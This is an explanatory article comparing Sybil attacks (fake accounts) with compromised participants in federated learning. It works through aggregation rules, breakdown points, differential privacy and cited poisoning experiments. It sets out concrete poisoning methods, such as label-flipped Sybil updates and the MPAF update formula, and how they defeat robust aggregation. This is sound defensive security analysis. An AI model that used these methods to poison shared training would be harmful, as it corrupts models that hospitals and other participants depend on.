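# Sybil attacks and corrupted participants in learning systems: two threat models and the defences they require

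## What is the difference between creating many accounts and corrupting existing ones?

Many machine-learning systems learn from contributions sent by accounts their operators don't control. Phones send changes to a keyboard model, shoppers send ratings, and visitors to a leaderboard send votes. Someone who wants to manipulate what such a system learns needs influence over some of those accounts, and there are two ways to get it. The first is a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many accounts and acts through all of them. The second is to corrupt accounts that real participants already hold, which happens when an attacker takes them over, for example through malware or phishing, or when the participants themselves turn malicious.

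The two attacks can look the same to the operator, since in both cases some accounts send bad contributions. They differ in how they change the proportion of bad accounts, how much money the attacker must spend, and which defences stop them. Researchers have measured both in federated learning, so this comparison starts there.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it at Google with phones in mind, since their photos and typed text are valuable for training but often too private to upload. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri among the deployments.

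Take a consortium of ten hospitals that want a model to predict which patients will die during their stay. None of them may send its records away. At the start of a round the server sends every hospital the current model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$. (With millions of phones it would pick a random fraction of them.) Hospital $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ records and ends up with a slightly different vector. The difference is its update, $\Delta_k$. It sends back the update together with the number $n_k$, and the server takes a weighted average:

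$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

Then the next round begins. This rule goes by the name of federated averaging, or FedAvg.

A hospital's weight is $n_k/n$, the number of records it declares divided by the total. If each of the ten hospitals has 10,000 records, each has a weight of one tenth. If a stranger then registers ten more "hospitals" and declares 10,000 records for each, $n$ rises to 200,000, the stranger's accounts together have a weight of one half, and each real hospital's weight falls to one twentieth. A single account that declared 100,000 records would also have a weight of one half. The server cannot count the records, because they never leave the hospital. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, remark that an attacker can easily inflate this weight by generating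 more data or cloning a dataset. In general, $s$ accounts that each declare $m$ records, against an honest total of $N$, get a share of $sm/(N+sm)$, so doubling the number of accounts has the same effect as doubling the records each one declares. An operator can cap declared sizes or ignore them, which leaves adding accounts as the only way to keep increasing the share.

An attacker needs only one account, whether created or corrupted, to control a plain average. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one bad participant who knows what the others sent can make any such weighted sum equal any vector $U$. With ten equally weighted participants, the attacker sends $10U$ minus the sum of the other nine updates, and the average is exactly $U$. The number of accounts starts to matter once the operator limits what one account can do, for example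 by capping the length of an update or replacing the average with a median, as any operator who expects attacks will want to do.

In the original paper, McMahan and colleagues assume a fixed set of $K$ clients and list corrupted updates among the practical issues beyond their scope. They also note that averaging works without knowing where an update came from, so clients could send theirs through the anonymising network Tor. This helps privacy but makes it harder to check whether twenty updates came from twenty hospitals.

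### Entities and identities

The distinction between an entity and an identity comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper on peer-to-peer networks. An entity is a person, organisation or machine that acts. An identity is what the entity presents to others, which here means an account. Peer-to-peer systems often store a file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it, but this works only if the machines are distinct. A computer with no physical knowledge of the others has only their identities to go on, so it may unknowingly choose the same entity several times.

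Douceur called "the forging of multiple identities" a Sybil attack. Brian Zill suggested the name, after F. R. Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The paper is best known for its argument that such forging is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. In its model, a correct entity presents one identity, while a faulty one may present a legitimate identity and any number of counterfeits. An identity can be as little as a hash of a cryptographic key, which a laptop can produce in an instant. After the stranger's registrations, the consortium has twenty identities but eleven entities.

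Suppose an attacker instead takes over two of the real hospitals. There are still ten accounts, each belonging to a real hospital. The attacker forged none of them, and controlling two gives the attacker no way to create an eleventh. Much of the theory of fault tolerance depends on that limit. People probably confuse this with a Sybil attack partly because one attacker controls multiple identities in both cases.

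### The Byzantine participant

Byzantine participants, in that theory, may behave in any way: crash, lie, or act correctly for a month and then lie. The term comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in the early 1980s to ask how processors can agree when some of them are faulty. Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. Their model has $n$ workers, up to $f$ of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers know the server's aggregation rule and what every other worker proposed, and they may coordinate. They need not be malicious, since a worker whose process stalls or whose data sample is skewed also counts as Byzantine.

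This model assumes about the worst possible behaviour from faulty participants, but it takes as given both the number of participants, $n$, and a bound, $f$, on how many are faulty. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2021) explain in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* that the classical results concern a setting in which all participants know each other from the start. In one of these results, if processors cannot authenticate messages, agreement is possible exactly when $n > 3f$. Such a condition helps only if the attacker cannot raise $f$ at will. In a permissionless system such as Bitcoin, anybody can join with as many identities as they like, so a bound on the number of faulty participants can no longer be assumed.

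The theory needs a limit on the number of accounts an attacker can control. Not knowing who is present does not by itself remove that limit. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point to a line of work in which participants may not know how many others there are, or their identifiers, but each has a single identifier and the adversary cannot obtain more. An attacker who corrupts two of ten hospitals stays within such a limit, with $n = 10$ accounts in total and $f = 2$ under the attacker's control. A stranger who registers ten new accounts alongside the ten hospitals makes $n = 20$ and $f = 10$, and can register 90 more tomorrow to make $n = 110$ and $f = 100$.

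### The two attackers side by side

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested both kinds of attacker on a consortium much like this one. They split 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, among ten simulated hospitals. Some experiments added between two and fifteen fake hospitals, while another added none and made one or two of the original ten malicious. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) make the corresponding comparison for consumer devices in *Fake or Compromised?* They criticise research on poisoning for splitting into two lines with incompatible assumptions about the attacker.

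| | Attacker registers ten new "hospitals" | Attacker takes over two real hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts controlled | 10 of 20, and more on demand | 2 of 10, and never more than 10 |
| Honest participants | All ten stay, each with half its former weight | Eight stay, each with its former weight |
| Honest data in view | None, only the shared model | The records of two hospitals |
| History of the accounts | None at first | Past honest updates, valid credentials |
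| Price of one more account | Another registration | Another break-in |

The first two rows are a matter of where the attacker's accounts enter the fraction. With $K$ honest accounts of equal weight, $s$ Sybils hold a share of $s/(K+s)$, while $c$ compromised accounts hold $c/K$. To reach a share $q$, an attacker therefore needs

$$s = \frac{q}{1-q}\,K \qquad\text{or}\qquad c = qK .$$

Mozaffari and colleagues report that, for a population of 1,000 clients, an attacker needs 112 fake clients or 100 compromised ones to control 10 per cent, and 251 or 200 to control 20 per cent. For half, the formulas give 1,000 or 500. A compromised account gives the attacker more influence than a fake one because it also reduces the number of honest clients, so a Sybil attacker needs more accounts to reach the same share.

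Equal weights are a simplification, because federated averaging weights each participant by the size of its training set. In one random split of the data by Tertulino and colleagues, the largest hospital held 105,576 admissions and the smallest 8,653, so the largest would have about twelve times the weight of the smallest. The fake participants in their experiments declared the average size of an honest training set, while the existing members that turned malicious were the largest ones. An attacker choosing which accounts to take over would presumably also pick the largest, in which case the number of corrupted accounts understates the damage.

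The percentage of accounts an attacker controls doesn't show whether honest data has been diluted or removed. When the stranger's accounts join, all ten hospitals still contribute to the average, but each counts for less. When two hospitals are corrupted, their honest contributions disappear. If one of them was the only member that treats a certain kind of patient, no honest member is left to teach the model about those patients. The defence that Fung and colleagues propose requires every class the model has to learn to appear in the data of at least one honest client. An attacker can break that condition by taking over the only honest client with data for a class, but not by adding fake accounts.

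The difference in what the two attackers know is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Every participant, fake or real, receives the shared model. As Fung and colleagues note, a Sybil attacker can compare successive rounds to learn how all clients together moved the model, though not what any one of them sent. An attacker inside a real hospital has this information and real records too, so it can compute what an honest update would look like. But a Sybil attacker may get data in some other way. Tertulino and colleagues gave some of their fake clients 5,000 records each, drawn from an honest hospital's training data. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a hybrid attack that uses data from a few compromised accounts to equip many fake ones.

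A new account has no record of good behaviour, but it can acquire one by behaving well. Tertulino and colleagues criticise systems that score participants on past conduct because honest newcomers start with no reputation, while a patient adversary can build one before attacking. In their experiment, the malicious members trained honestly until round 10 and then attacked. An attacker who compromises an existing participant, such as a hospital, takes over the reputation it already has.

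Mozaffari and colleagues consider a fake client generally far less costly than a compromised one. One machine can emulate many phones, whereas each takeover has to get past a particular owner's defences. This ordering depends on how the system admits members. If a health ministry has to certify every hospital before its updates count, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt the ministry to add a fake hospital, which might well cost more than a break-in.

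### How control is gained and what is sent

The content of the malicious updates is a separate question, so none of the five points mentions it. At one stage in the experiments by Tertulino and colleagues, both attackers trained on patient records with the outcomes inverted, so that deaths counted as survivals and vice versa. An invented hospital and a captured one can both do this, and if they used the same records and training procedure, their updates would have the same effect.

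"Poisoning" describes what an account sends and "Sybil" describes where the account came from, so an attack can be both. Ten fake hospitals that train on inverted outcomes are Sybils, poisoners and Byzantine participants at once. Surveys tend to blur this distinction. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists Byzantine attacks, poisoning and Sybil attacks side by side, as if a given attack were only one of the three. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly divides poisoning attacks into data poisoning, model poisoning and Sybil-based poisoning.

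Papers use the word "Sybil" inconsistently. Fung and colleagues define the attack as joining under multiple colluding aliases, but then let their attacker get past account checks by compromising honest clients. According to *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020), a Sybil attacker may create fake clients or "collude compromised devices", and in its experiments, randomly chosen clients are corrupted. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) describes one vehicle creating fake vehicle identities, but adds that the attacker may have stolen them from compromised vehicles. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) more carefully separates a Sybil attack, in which a malicious server simulates fake devices, from an attack in which the server favours previously compromised devices.

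An experiment that corrupts existing clients doesn't change the total number of accounts. It therefore measures takeover, even if the paper's title refers to Sybil attacks, and a defence that passes it may never have been tested against an attacker who can add accounts.

From here on, a Sybil is an account that the attacker created and that has no separate participant behind it. A compromised account is a genuine participant's account that someone uses maliciously, whether that is its owner or another person. These definitions settle most borderline cases. If a real hospital turns malicious and registers nine more accounts, its original account is compromised and the nine new ones are Sybils. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the attacker rents hijacked cameras and routers from a botnet and installs the federated learning application on devices that never had it. These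 accounts are Sybils because the attacker created them, even though the devices belong to other people.

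## Why do guarantees against a minority of bad accounts fail when accounts are free?

An operator who expects some bad updates will usually replace the plain average with a rule that limits how far a few accounts can move the model, such as the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or norm clipping. Each rule's guarantee either holds only if the number of bad accounts meets some condition or weakens as that number grows. If accounts are free, an attacker can keep registering fake hospitals until the condition fails or the guarantee is too weak to be useful. An attacker who has to break into real hospitals may never control enough of them to do this.

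### Four aggregation rules and their conditions

As before, $n$ is the number of accounts that send updates in a round and $f$ the number of bad ones.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $n$ values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. To compute the trimmed mean, the server also sorts each parameter's values, but it removes a share $\beta$ of them from each end and averages the rest.

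Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved guarantees for both. They consider $n$ machines with $r$ records each, a share $\alpha$ of them Byzantine, and ask how far the trained parameters end up from the best ones. For the trimmed mean with a well-chosen $\beta$, and for a mathematically convenient class of models (those with a strongly convex loss), the distance is at most of the order

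$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The term $1/\sqrt{nr}$ is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without any attacker. The term $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ is the damage from the bad machines, and it grows in proportion to their share. The median has an extra term of order $1/r$. Yin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can beat the order of the two terms above, so these are good guarantees where they apply.

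For the trimmed mean, the guarantees apply if $\alpha \le \beta < 1/2$. The operator must therefore know an upper bound on the share of bad accounts, and the model loses accuracy if that bound is set too high. The median does not require this bound, but $\alpha$ must stay below one half by a margin that depends on the number of machines and parameters. In practice the theorem requires more machines than parameters, which rules out almost any neural network trained by ten hospitals. Both proofs also assume that honest machines draw their records from the same distribution, but hospitals treat different patients.

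The median and the trimmed mean can still work outside the conditions of the proofs. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which had wrong labels (each 0 relabelled as 9, each 1 as 8, and so on). With plain averaging, test accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean.

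Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates. The server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the one with the lowest score. MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners tend to prefer, averages several low-scoring updates. An update far from the honest ones can get a low score only if enough other bad updates lie near it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if $n > 2f + 2$ and honest updates are accurate enough, Krum's output points on average in roughly the right direction for training to make progress.

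In norm clipping, as Mozaffari and colleagues describe it, the server scales any update longer than a maximum length $\tau$ down to $\tau$, then takes the average. No single account can contribute more than $\tau/n$ to the average, in any direction. This guarantee is weaker, but it has no condition on $f$.

Mozaffari and colleagues also sort the rules by what the operator has to know. The trimmed mean and Krum need the number of bad accounts as a setting, while the median and norm clipping do not. That number is hard to estimate even when membership is fixed, and when accounts are free, the attacker can change it between rounds.

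### Replacing inputs and adding them

The breakdown point, a standard measure in statistics, is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Donoho and Huber introduced the finite-sample version in 1983. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, sets out two ways to count the bad inputs. Replacing $c$ of $K$ good values gives the fraction $c/K$, the same as for takeovers, and adding $s$ bad values to $K$ good ones gives $s/(K+s)$, the same as for fakes. As restated in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), Donoho and Huber's definition adds arbitrary values to a good sample.

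If ten hospitals send the values 1 through 10 for some parameter, the median is 5.5. Suppose an attacker takes over four of them and sends a million from each. Six honest values remain, so the fifth and sixth values in order are both honest and the median cannot exceed 9.5. If the attacker takes over a fifth hospital, the sixth value becomes a million and the median jumps to about half a million.

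If the attacker instead leaves the real hospitals alone and registers nine fake ones that each send a million, the median of the 19 values is 10, the largest honest value. With a tenth fake, the middle two of the 20 values are 10 and a million, so the median is again about half a million. The median therefore withstands at most four replacements or nine additions.

"Survives" means only that the result stays within the range of the honest values, but it still moves. Each fake account raises the median by half a unit, so nine of them move it from 5.5 to 10. Each takeover can raise it by a whole unit, because a high value replaces a low one. In this worst case, the attacker captures the hospitals with the lowest values, which is usually impossible to do for every parameter at once. Taking over four hospitals at random would raise the median to about 8.6 on average, while adding four fake accounts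 raises it to 7.5.

Krum's condition gives smaller numbers. With $c$ takeovers the total stays at ten accounts, so the guarantee requires $10 > 2c + 2$, which allows at most three takeovers. With $s$ fakes the total rises to $10 + s$, so it requires $10 + s > 2s + 2$, which allows at most seven fakes.

With seven fakes and $f$ set to seven, Krum scores each update by its distances to the $17 - 7 - 2 = 8$ nearest others. A fake has only six fellow fakes, so its score includes at least two honest updates and is large if the fake lies far from them. An honest update has nine honest neighbours, so all eight updates in its score can be honest. With nine fakes and $f$ set to nine, the score still covers eight updates, but a fake now has eight fellow fakes. If all nine send the same vector, their score is zero, and the server adopts that vector wherever it lies. With eight fakes, each fake's score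 still includes at least one honest update, so Krum does not fail completely, but its proof no longer applies.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a variant of Krum that ignores the $f$ furthest updates instead of $f+1$. The bound holds whenever $n > 2f$, so the limits are the same as for the median, at most four takeovers or nine fake accounts.

Krum's guarantee also loses much of its value before it lapses, because it requires honest updates to be more accurate as attackers gain accounts. With ten hospitals and no attacker, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient (the vector that honest updates estimate) to be at least about 4.5 times as long as the typical error in an honest update. The factor rises to about 9 if an attacker takes over three of the hospitals, and to about 32 if the attacker instead adds seven accounts. Few training runs would meet the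 last requirement for long, since gradients shrink as a model approaches its optimum.

The table shows the largest numbers of bad accounts for which each condition still holds, starting with ten honest hospitals. The limits for the trimmed mean depend on how much it cuts, which here is 30 per cent at each end.

| Rule | Condition | Takeovers among the ten | Fakes added to the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
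| Plain average | $f = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.3$ | $f/n \le 0.3$ | 3 | 4 |
| Krum | $n > 2f + 2$ | 3 | 7 |
| Median | $n > 2f$ | 4 | 9 |

The difference between takeovers and fakes nearly vanishes when both are expressed as shares of all accounts. With ten honest accounts, the median fails after five takeovers or ten added fakes, and in both cases half the accounts are bad. Serfling proves that the two breakdown points approach the same limit in large samples, if a limit exists, and concludes that they are interchangeable for practical purposes. He also excuses comparisons between one estimator's addition figure and another's replacement figure. He is right for someone choosing between estimators, but not for an operator who wants to know how many accounts an attacker needs, because breaking a rule that fails at a bad share $q$ takes $1/(1-q)$ times as many fakes as takeovers.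 That factor is two for the median and about 1.4 for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of all pairwise averages and fails at about 29 per cent.

One takeover does as much to break the median as two fake accounts, so fakes are the cheaper choice only if a registration costs less than half as much as a break-in. An attacker can take over at most ten accounts but can register any number of fakes. When registrations cost almost nothing, needing twice as many fakes does not protect the median.

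The operator also can't check whether the condition still holds, because the server can count $n$ but not $f$. Suppose the ten-hospital consortium uses Krum with $f = 3$, and membership then rises to twenty. The operator might leave $f$ at 3, or might reason that 30 per cent of the members could be bad and raise it to 6. If all ten newcomers belong to one stranger, both settings are too low, and the operator can't tell this from the count.

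### Why a better rule does not help

Aggregation rules with a breakdown point above one half exist, but they are useless. For example, a server that ignores every update and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, since no attacker can change its output. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) excludes such rules by considering only equivariant estimators, roughly those whose output shifts by the same amount as the inputs when all the inputs shift equally. Among these, the best possible breakdown point is one half, which the median reaches. The plain mean has the worst possible one, $1/(K+1)$, since a single added value can move it anywhere.

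The limit is one half because of a symmetry between honest and fake accounts. Suppose ten hospitals send updates scattered around one point, and ten fake accounts send updates with the same scatter around another. Someone who sees only the twenty updates cannot tell which ten are honest. Any rule that follows the honest group here would follow the fakes if the two groups swapped updates.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put a number on the damage that occurs before this point. They define the robustness coefficient of a rule as the worst-case squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For any rule with a finite coefficient, $n$ must exceed $2f$, and the coefficient is at least

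$$\frac{f}{n - 2f}.$$

This floor is $c/(K-2c)$ with $c$ takeovers and $s/(K-s)$ with $s$ fakes. For ten hospitals, four takeovers raise it to 2, while four fakes raise it only to 0.67. Nine fakes raise it to 9, so in the worst case even the best possible rule can return a result three standard deviations from the honest average. With ten fakes, there is no finite bound.

This is a lower bound, and known rules do worse. For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove an upper bound of about $5.8\,(n-f)/(n-2f)$, a small improvement on the factor of 6 in *Fixing by Mixing*. With nine fake accounts and ten hospitals, that bound is 58. Sharper analysis can help an operator estimate what a given number of bad accounts can do, but it doesn't limit that number.

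As the theory predicts, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all failed in the hospital experiments of Tertulino and colleagues once half the participants were Sybils trained on flipped labels. Even a minority of participants can undermine these rules with carefully designed updates.

### Limits on what each account can do

Norm clipping looks like a way around the problem, since it has no threshold at one half. An average of vectors no longer than $\tau$ is itself no longer than $\tau$, so no number of fakes can push it arbitrarily far. But the limit applies to each account, and someone with $s$ accounts gets $s$ allowances. If the ten hospitals become $K$ in general, the fakes can contribute up to

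$$\frac{s\,\tau}{K+s}$$

to the average, compared with $c\,\tau/K$ for $c$ takeovers. With ten hospitals, one fake contributes up to $0.09\tau$, ten contribute $0.5\tau$ and ninety contribute $0.9\tau$. Two takeovers contribute $0.2\tau$. As fakes multiply, their contribution approaches the full $\tau$, and the hospitals' contribution approaches zero.

The attacker may succeed with far fewer than half the accounts. Honest updates differ and partly cancel, whereas fake accounts can all push in the same direction. If the ten hospitals' updates add up to a vector of length $2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the clipping limit, two fake accounts that each send a vector of length $\tau$ in the opposite direction cancel all ten, and a third reverses the model's movement in that round. Once $\tau$ is small enough to clip the honest updates too, lowering it further doesn't help, because that shrinks honest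 and fake updates alike.

Differential privacy gives a more general limit per account. Its purpose is privacy, and it requires that the result of training depend very little on whether any one participant took part. In federated learning the server can achieve this by clipping every update and adding random noise to the total. Formally, a training procedure $M$ is differentially private at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sets of accounts $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one account, and any set $O$ of possible models,

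$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O].$$

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because no single account can change the result much. At $\varepsilon = 1$, adding one account can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e$, about 2.7. Adding $k$ accounts applies this kind of bound $k$ times, so the factor can reach $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and a guarantee at level $\varepsilon$ for one account becomes a guarantee at level $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$. With ten accounts and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

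Suppose that, without an attacker, training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that overlooks a certain kind of patient. One fake account can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. With ten fake accounts the bound is 2.2 per cent, and with fourteen it exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer rules anything out. These are upper bounds, and ten fake accounts might achieve much less, but the operator has no guarantee that they will.

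Under the definition above, each takeover weakens this protection as much as two fake accounts do, because it removes an honest account and adds a bad one. Five takeovers therefore allow the same factor of 22,000 as ten fakes. The same two-to-one ratio applies to the median.

An operator could start with a stronger guarantee. Limiting the combined effect of ten accounts to a factor of $e$ requires $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each, which usually means about ten times as much noise and a less accurate model. The attacker can then register a hundred accounts. Many practical schemes also allow a small probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $\delta$ grows with the number of accounts too. At $\varepsilon = 1$, ten accounts multiply $\delta$ by about 12,800.

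All of this assumes that the server does the clipping and adds the noise. In *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, each client adds its own noise before sending its update. Corrupted clients attack by adding more noise than they should, and the privacy guarantee for honest clients does not prevent this.

Certified defences specify how many bad accounts they can tolerate. In one design, the server sorts accounts into 100 groups by a hash of their identifiers and trains a separate model on each group. For a new patient, it uses the majority prediction of the 100 models. Suppose 70 models predict that the patient will survive and 30 that she will die. A bad account can affect only its own group's model, so 19 bad accounts can change at most 19 predictions, which still leaves a majority of at least 51 to 49 for survival. The prediction is therefore certified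 against 19 bad accounts, whatever they send and whether they are fake accounts or real ones that an attacker has taken over.

If a certificate covers only 19 bad accounts, a twentieth can produce a tie and a twenty-first can reverse the result. The certificate might be very useful against an attacker who has to break into hospitals or phones one at a time, but an attacker with free accounts can quickly register 21. If new identifiers are free, the attacker can also generate them until one hashes into a group that still needs a bad account, so the random grouping gives no extra protection.

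### Random selection of clients

A server training with ten hospitals can wait for every update, but one training with millions of phones picks a small number in each round. The conditions above then apply to the accounts it picked, and most of those can be bad by chance even when bad accounts make up well under half of the pool.

Suppose the server picks 25 clients at random from a large pool in which a share $q$ of the accounts is bad. A majority means at least 13, so the probability is

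$$\sum_{j=13}^{25} \binom{25}{j} q^j (1-q)^{25-j}.$$

The chance of a bad majority in a single round is 0.037 per cent, or about one in 2,700, when $q = 20$ per cent, and about 15 per cent when $q = 40$ per cent. Training takes many rounds, so the risk accumulates. Over 1,000 rounds, a pool with 20 per cent bad accounts has a 31 per cent chance of producing at least one bad majority. With 40 per cent bad accounts, the chance reaches 81 per cent within ten rounds.

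Krum fails sooner, since its condition allows at most 11 bad clients out of 25. The chance that a round includes 12 or more is 0.15 per cent when 20 per cent of accounts are bad, and 27 per cent when 40 per cent are bad.

In a round with a bad majority, the attacker can set the median to any value. Later rounds with honest majorities may repair some of the damage, but at 40 per cent, bad majorities recur often.

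In a population of 1,000 honest clients, an attacker who wants to raise the share of bad accounts from 20 to 40 per cent needs 200 more takeovers (from 200 to 400) or about 417 more fakes (from 250 to 667). The operator can respond by picking more clients per round. If it picks 100 instead of 25 from a pool with 40 per cent bad accounts, fewer than 2 per cent of rounds have a bad majority. Larger samples resemble the pool more closely, so they help only while most of the pool is honest. Once the attacker has registered more than 1,000 fakes, larger samples make a bad majority more likely.

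### From accounts to entities

All these thresholds are shares of accounts, but an operator cares about how many dishonest people or organisations the system can withstand. By Douceur's conversion, a system that tolerates a share $p$ of faulty identities tolerates only a share $p/g$ of faulty entities if each one can present $g$ identities. A rule that tolerates bad accounts up to one half therefore tolerates only 5 per cent of entities being faulty if each faulty entity can hold ten identities.

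Douceur states this without a derivation, and it is somewhat pessimistic because it ignores that fakes enlarge the total. If a share $x$ of entities is faulty and each of those presents $g$ identities, while every honest entity presents one, the bad share of identities is $gx/(gx + 1 - x)$. It reaches $p$ when

$$x = \frac{p}{p + g(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 1/2$ and $g = 10$, this fraction is one eleventh, or about 9 per cent, as in the example of the stranger who registers ten accounts beside ten hospitals. In a pure takeover, each captured hospital still has a single account, so $g = 1$ and both formulas reduce to $p$.

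Whichever formula one uses, the tolerated share of entities falls towards zero as $g$ grows, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how tightly $g$ is limited. Douceur considered a system that has no identity authority and tests each newcomer's resources, for example with a computational puzzle. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present at least $\rho$ identities. If the system tests newcomers at different times, a single machine can pass one test after another, and $g$ has no limit.

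## What can an attacker do with many fake accounts?

An outsider who registers ten fake hospitals can use them to outvote the honest hospitals, skew the model without having any patient records, or keep training from ever finishing. The fakes can also defeat protections that rely on a minimum number of independent participants. An attacker who does this wants to extract information from the system, and robust aggregation does not prevent that.

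### Outvoting the honest clients on one class

In 2018 Fung and colleagues trained a one-layer model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held all the images of one digit. The attacker added one or two Sybils that held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s recognised as 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
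| 1s taken for 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils are only a sixth of the twelve accounts, but just one of the ten honest clients has any 1s, so the Sybils outnumber the honest clients two to one on that digit. With a single Sybil, the numbers are equal, and the model splits the 1s between the correct label and the attacker's.

Giving each client one digit is an extreme way to divide the data, but with a plain average it makes little difference to the attack. Each client trained on a batch of 50 images per round. If the ten honest clients had all held the ten digits in equal numbers, about five images in each batch would have been 1s, or about 50 in total. The two Sybils would still have supplied 100 mislabelled 1s. The attacker gains by concentrating each fake account's influence on one class, while the honest clients' influence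 is spread across all the classes in their data.

So if a class makes up a share $r$ of the honest data, and $K$ honest clients have equal weight, the attacker needs roughly

$$s > rK$$

As a rule of thumb for plain averaging, an attacker who targets one class needs enough Sybils to outweigh the honest participants on that class. For a condition that causes 1 per cent of admissions at a thousand hospitals, eleven fake hospitals would be enough, though a real model might take more.

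The division of the data matters much more once the operator switches to a robust rule. The Sybils' updates stand out if all honest clients hold similar data and so send similar updates, but not if each client holds different data, because then the honest updates also differ from one another. Two years later, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, tested MultiKrum, the median and the trimmed mean against the digit attack and concluded that none of them is effective, particularly against many Sybils.

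Fung and colleagues even gave MultiKrum the exact number of Sybils. With two Sybils, MultiKrum scores each update by its distance to the eight nearest others. The two Sybils train on the same images and send almost the same update, while each honest client trains on a different digit and sends an update that isn't close to any other. Other things being equal, the Sybils get the best scores and MultiKrum discards honest clients. Fung and colleagues based their own defence, FoolsGold, on this similarity between Sybils.

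### Dragging the model without any data

The Sybils in the digit experiment had real images to mislabel. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) asked what fake clients could do with only the shared model that the server sends them. The attacker has no data and doesn't know the aggregation rule or the learning rate.

The attacker first picks a "base model" $w'$ that has the same structure as the shared model and poor accuracy. Random parameters will do. In round $t$, every fake client sends the same update,

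$$g_t = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

which points from the current model $w_t$ to the base model. The factor $\lambda$ makes it longer, and was a million in most of the experiments.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and usually added 100 fakes, or 9 per cent of all accounts (they call this 10 per cent because they divide by the number of genuine clients). With a plain average, ten fakes were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. This is unsurprising, since a single account can control a plain average, and fakes that sent random noise worked just as well.

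The direction of the updates began to matter when the server used the trimmed mean. On Purchase, a dataset of 197,324 shopping records that the model had to sort into 100 types of customer, MPAF cut accuracy by 32 per cent with 100 fake accounts and by 49 per cent with 250. Two simpler attacks, one that sent random noise and one that reversed the model's latest movement, cut accuracy by at most 4 per cent with 100 fake accounts. Cao and Gong suspect that the simpler attacks partly cancel out because they push in different directions from round to round, whereas MPAF always pulls towards the same point.

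The attack worked even though the server in these tests knew how many fakes there were and trimmed exactly that many values from each end. If a parameter's value in the base model is higher than its current value, all 100 fakes send an enormous positive number. The server removes the 100 largest values, which are the fakes, and the 100 smallest, which are honest. The fakes' numbers never enter the average, but neither do the low honest values that would have balanced the high ones. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the result is about 0.2 standard deviations too high with 100 fakes and 0.4 with 250. The median has the same weakness, with an error of about 0.13 standard deviations for 100 fakes.

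An error of this size would do little harm in a single round, but here it points in the same direction for hundreds of rounds. The calculation also accounts for their finding that raising $\lambda$ stops helping the attacker beyond a certain point, because once the fakes' values lie outside the honest range, the trimmed mean discards them whatever their size.

Adding norm clipping helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the model reached 85 per cent accuracy with no attack and no clipping. Under attack, when the server clipped updates before taking the trimmed mean, the best accuracy at any clipping limit was 68 per cent. Tighter limits reduced the damage from the attack but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. Picking only 1 per cent of clients each round did not help much either, since fake and genuine clients have the same chance of selection.

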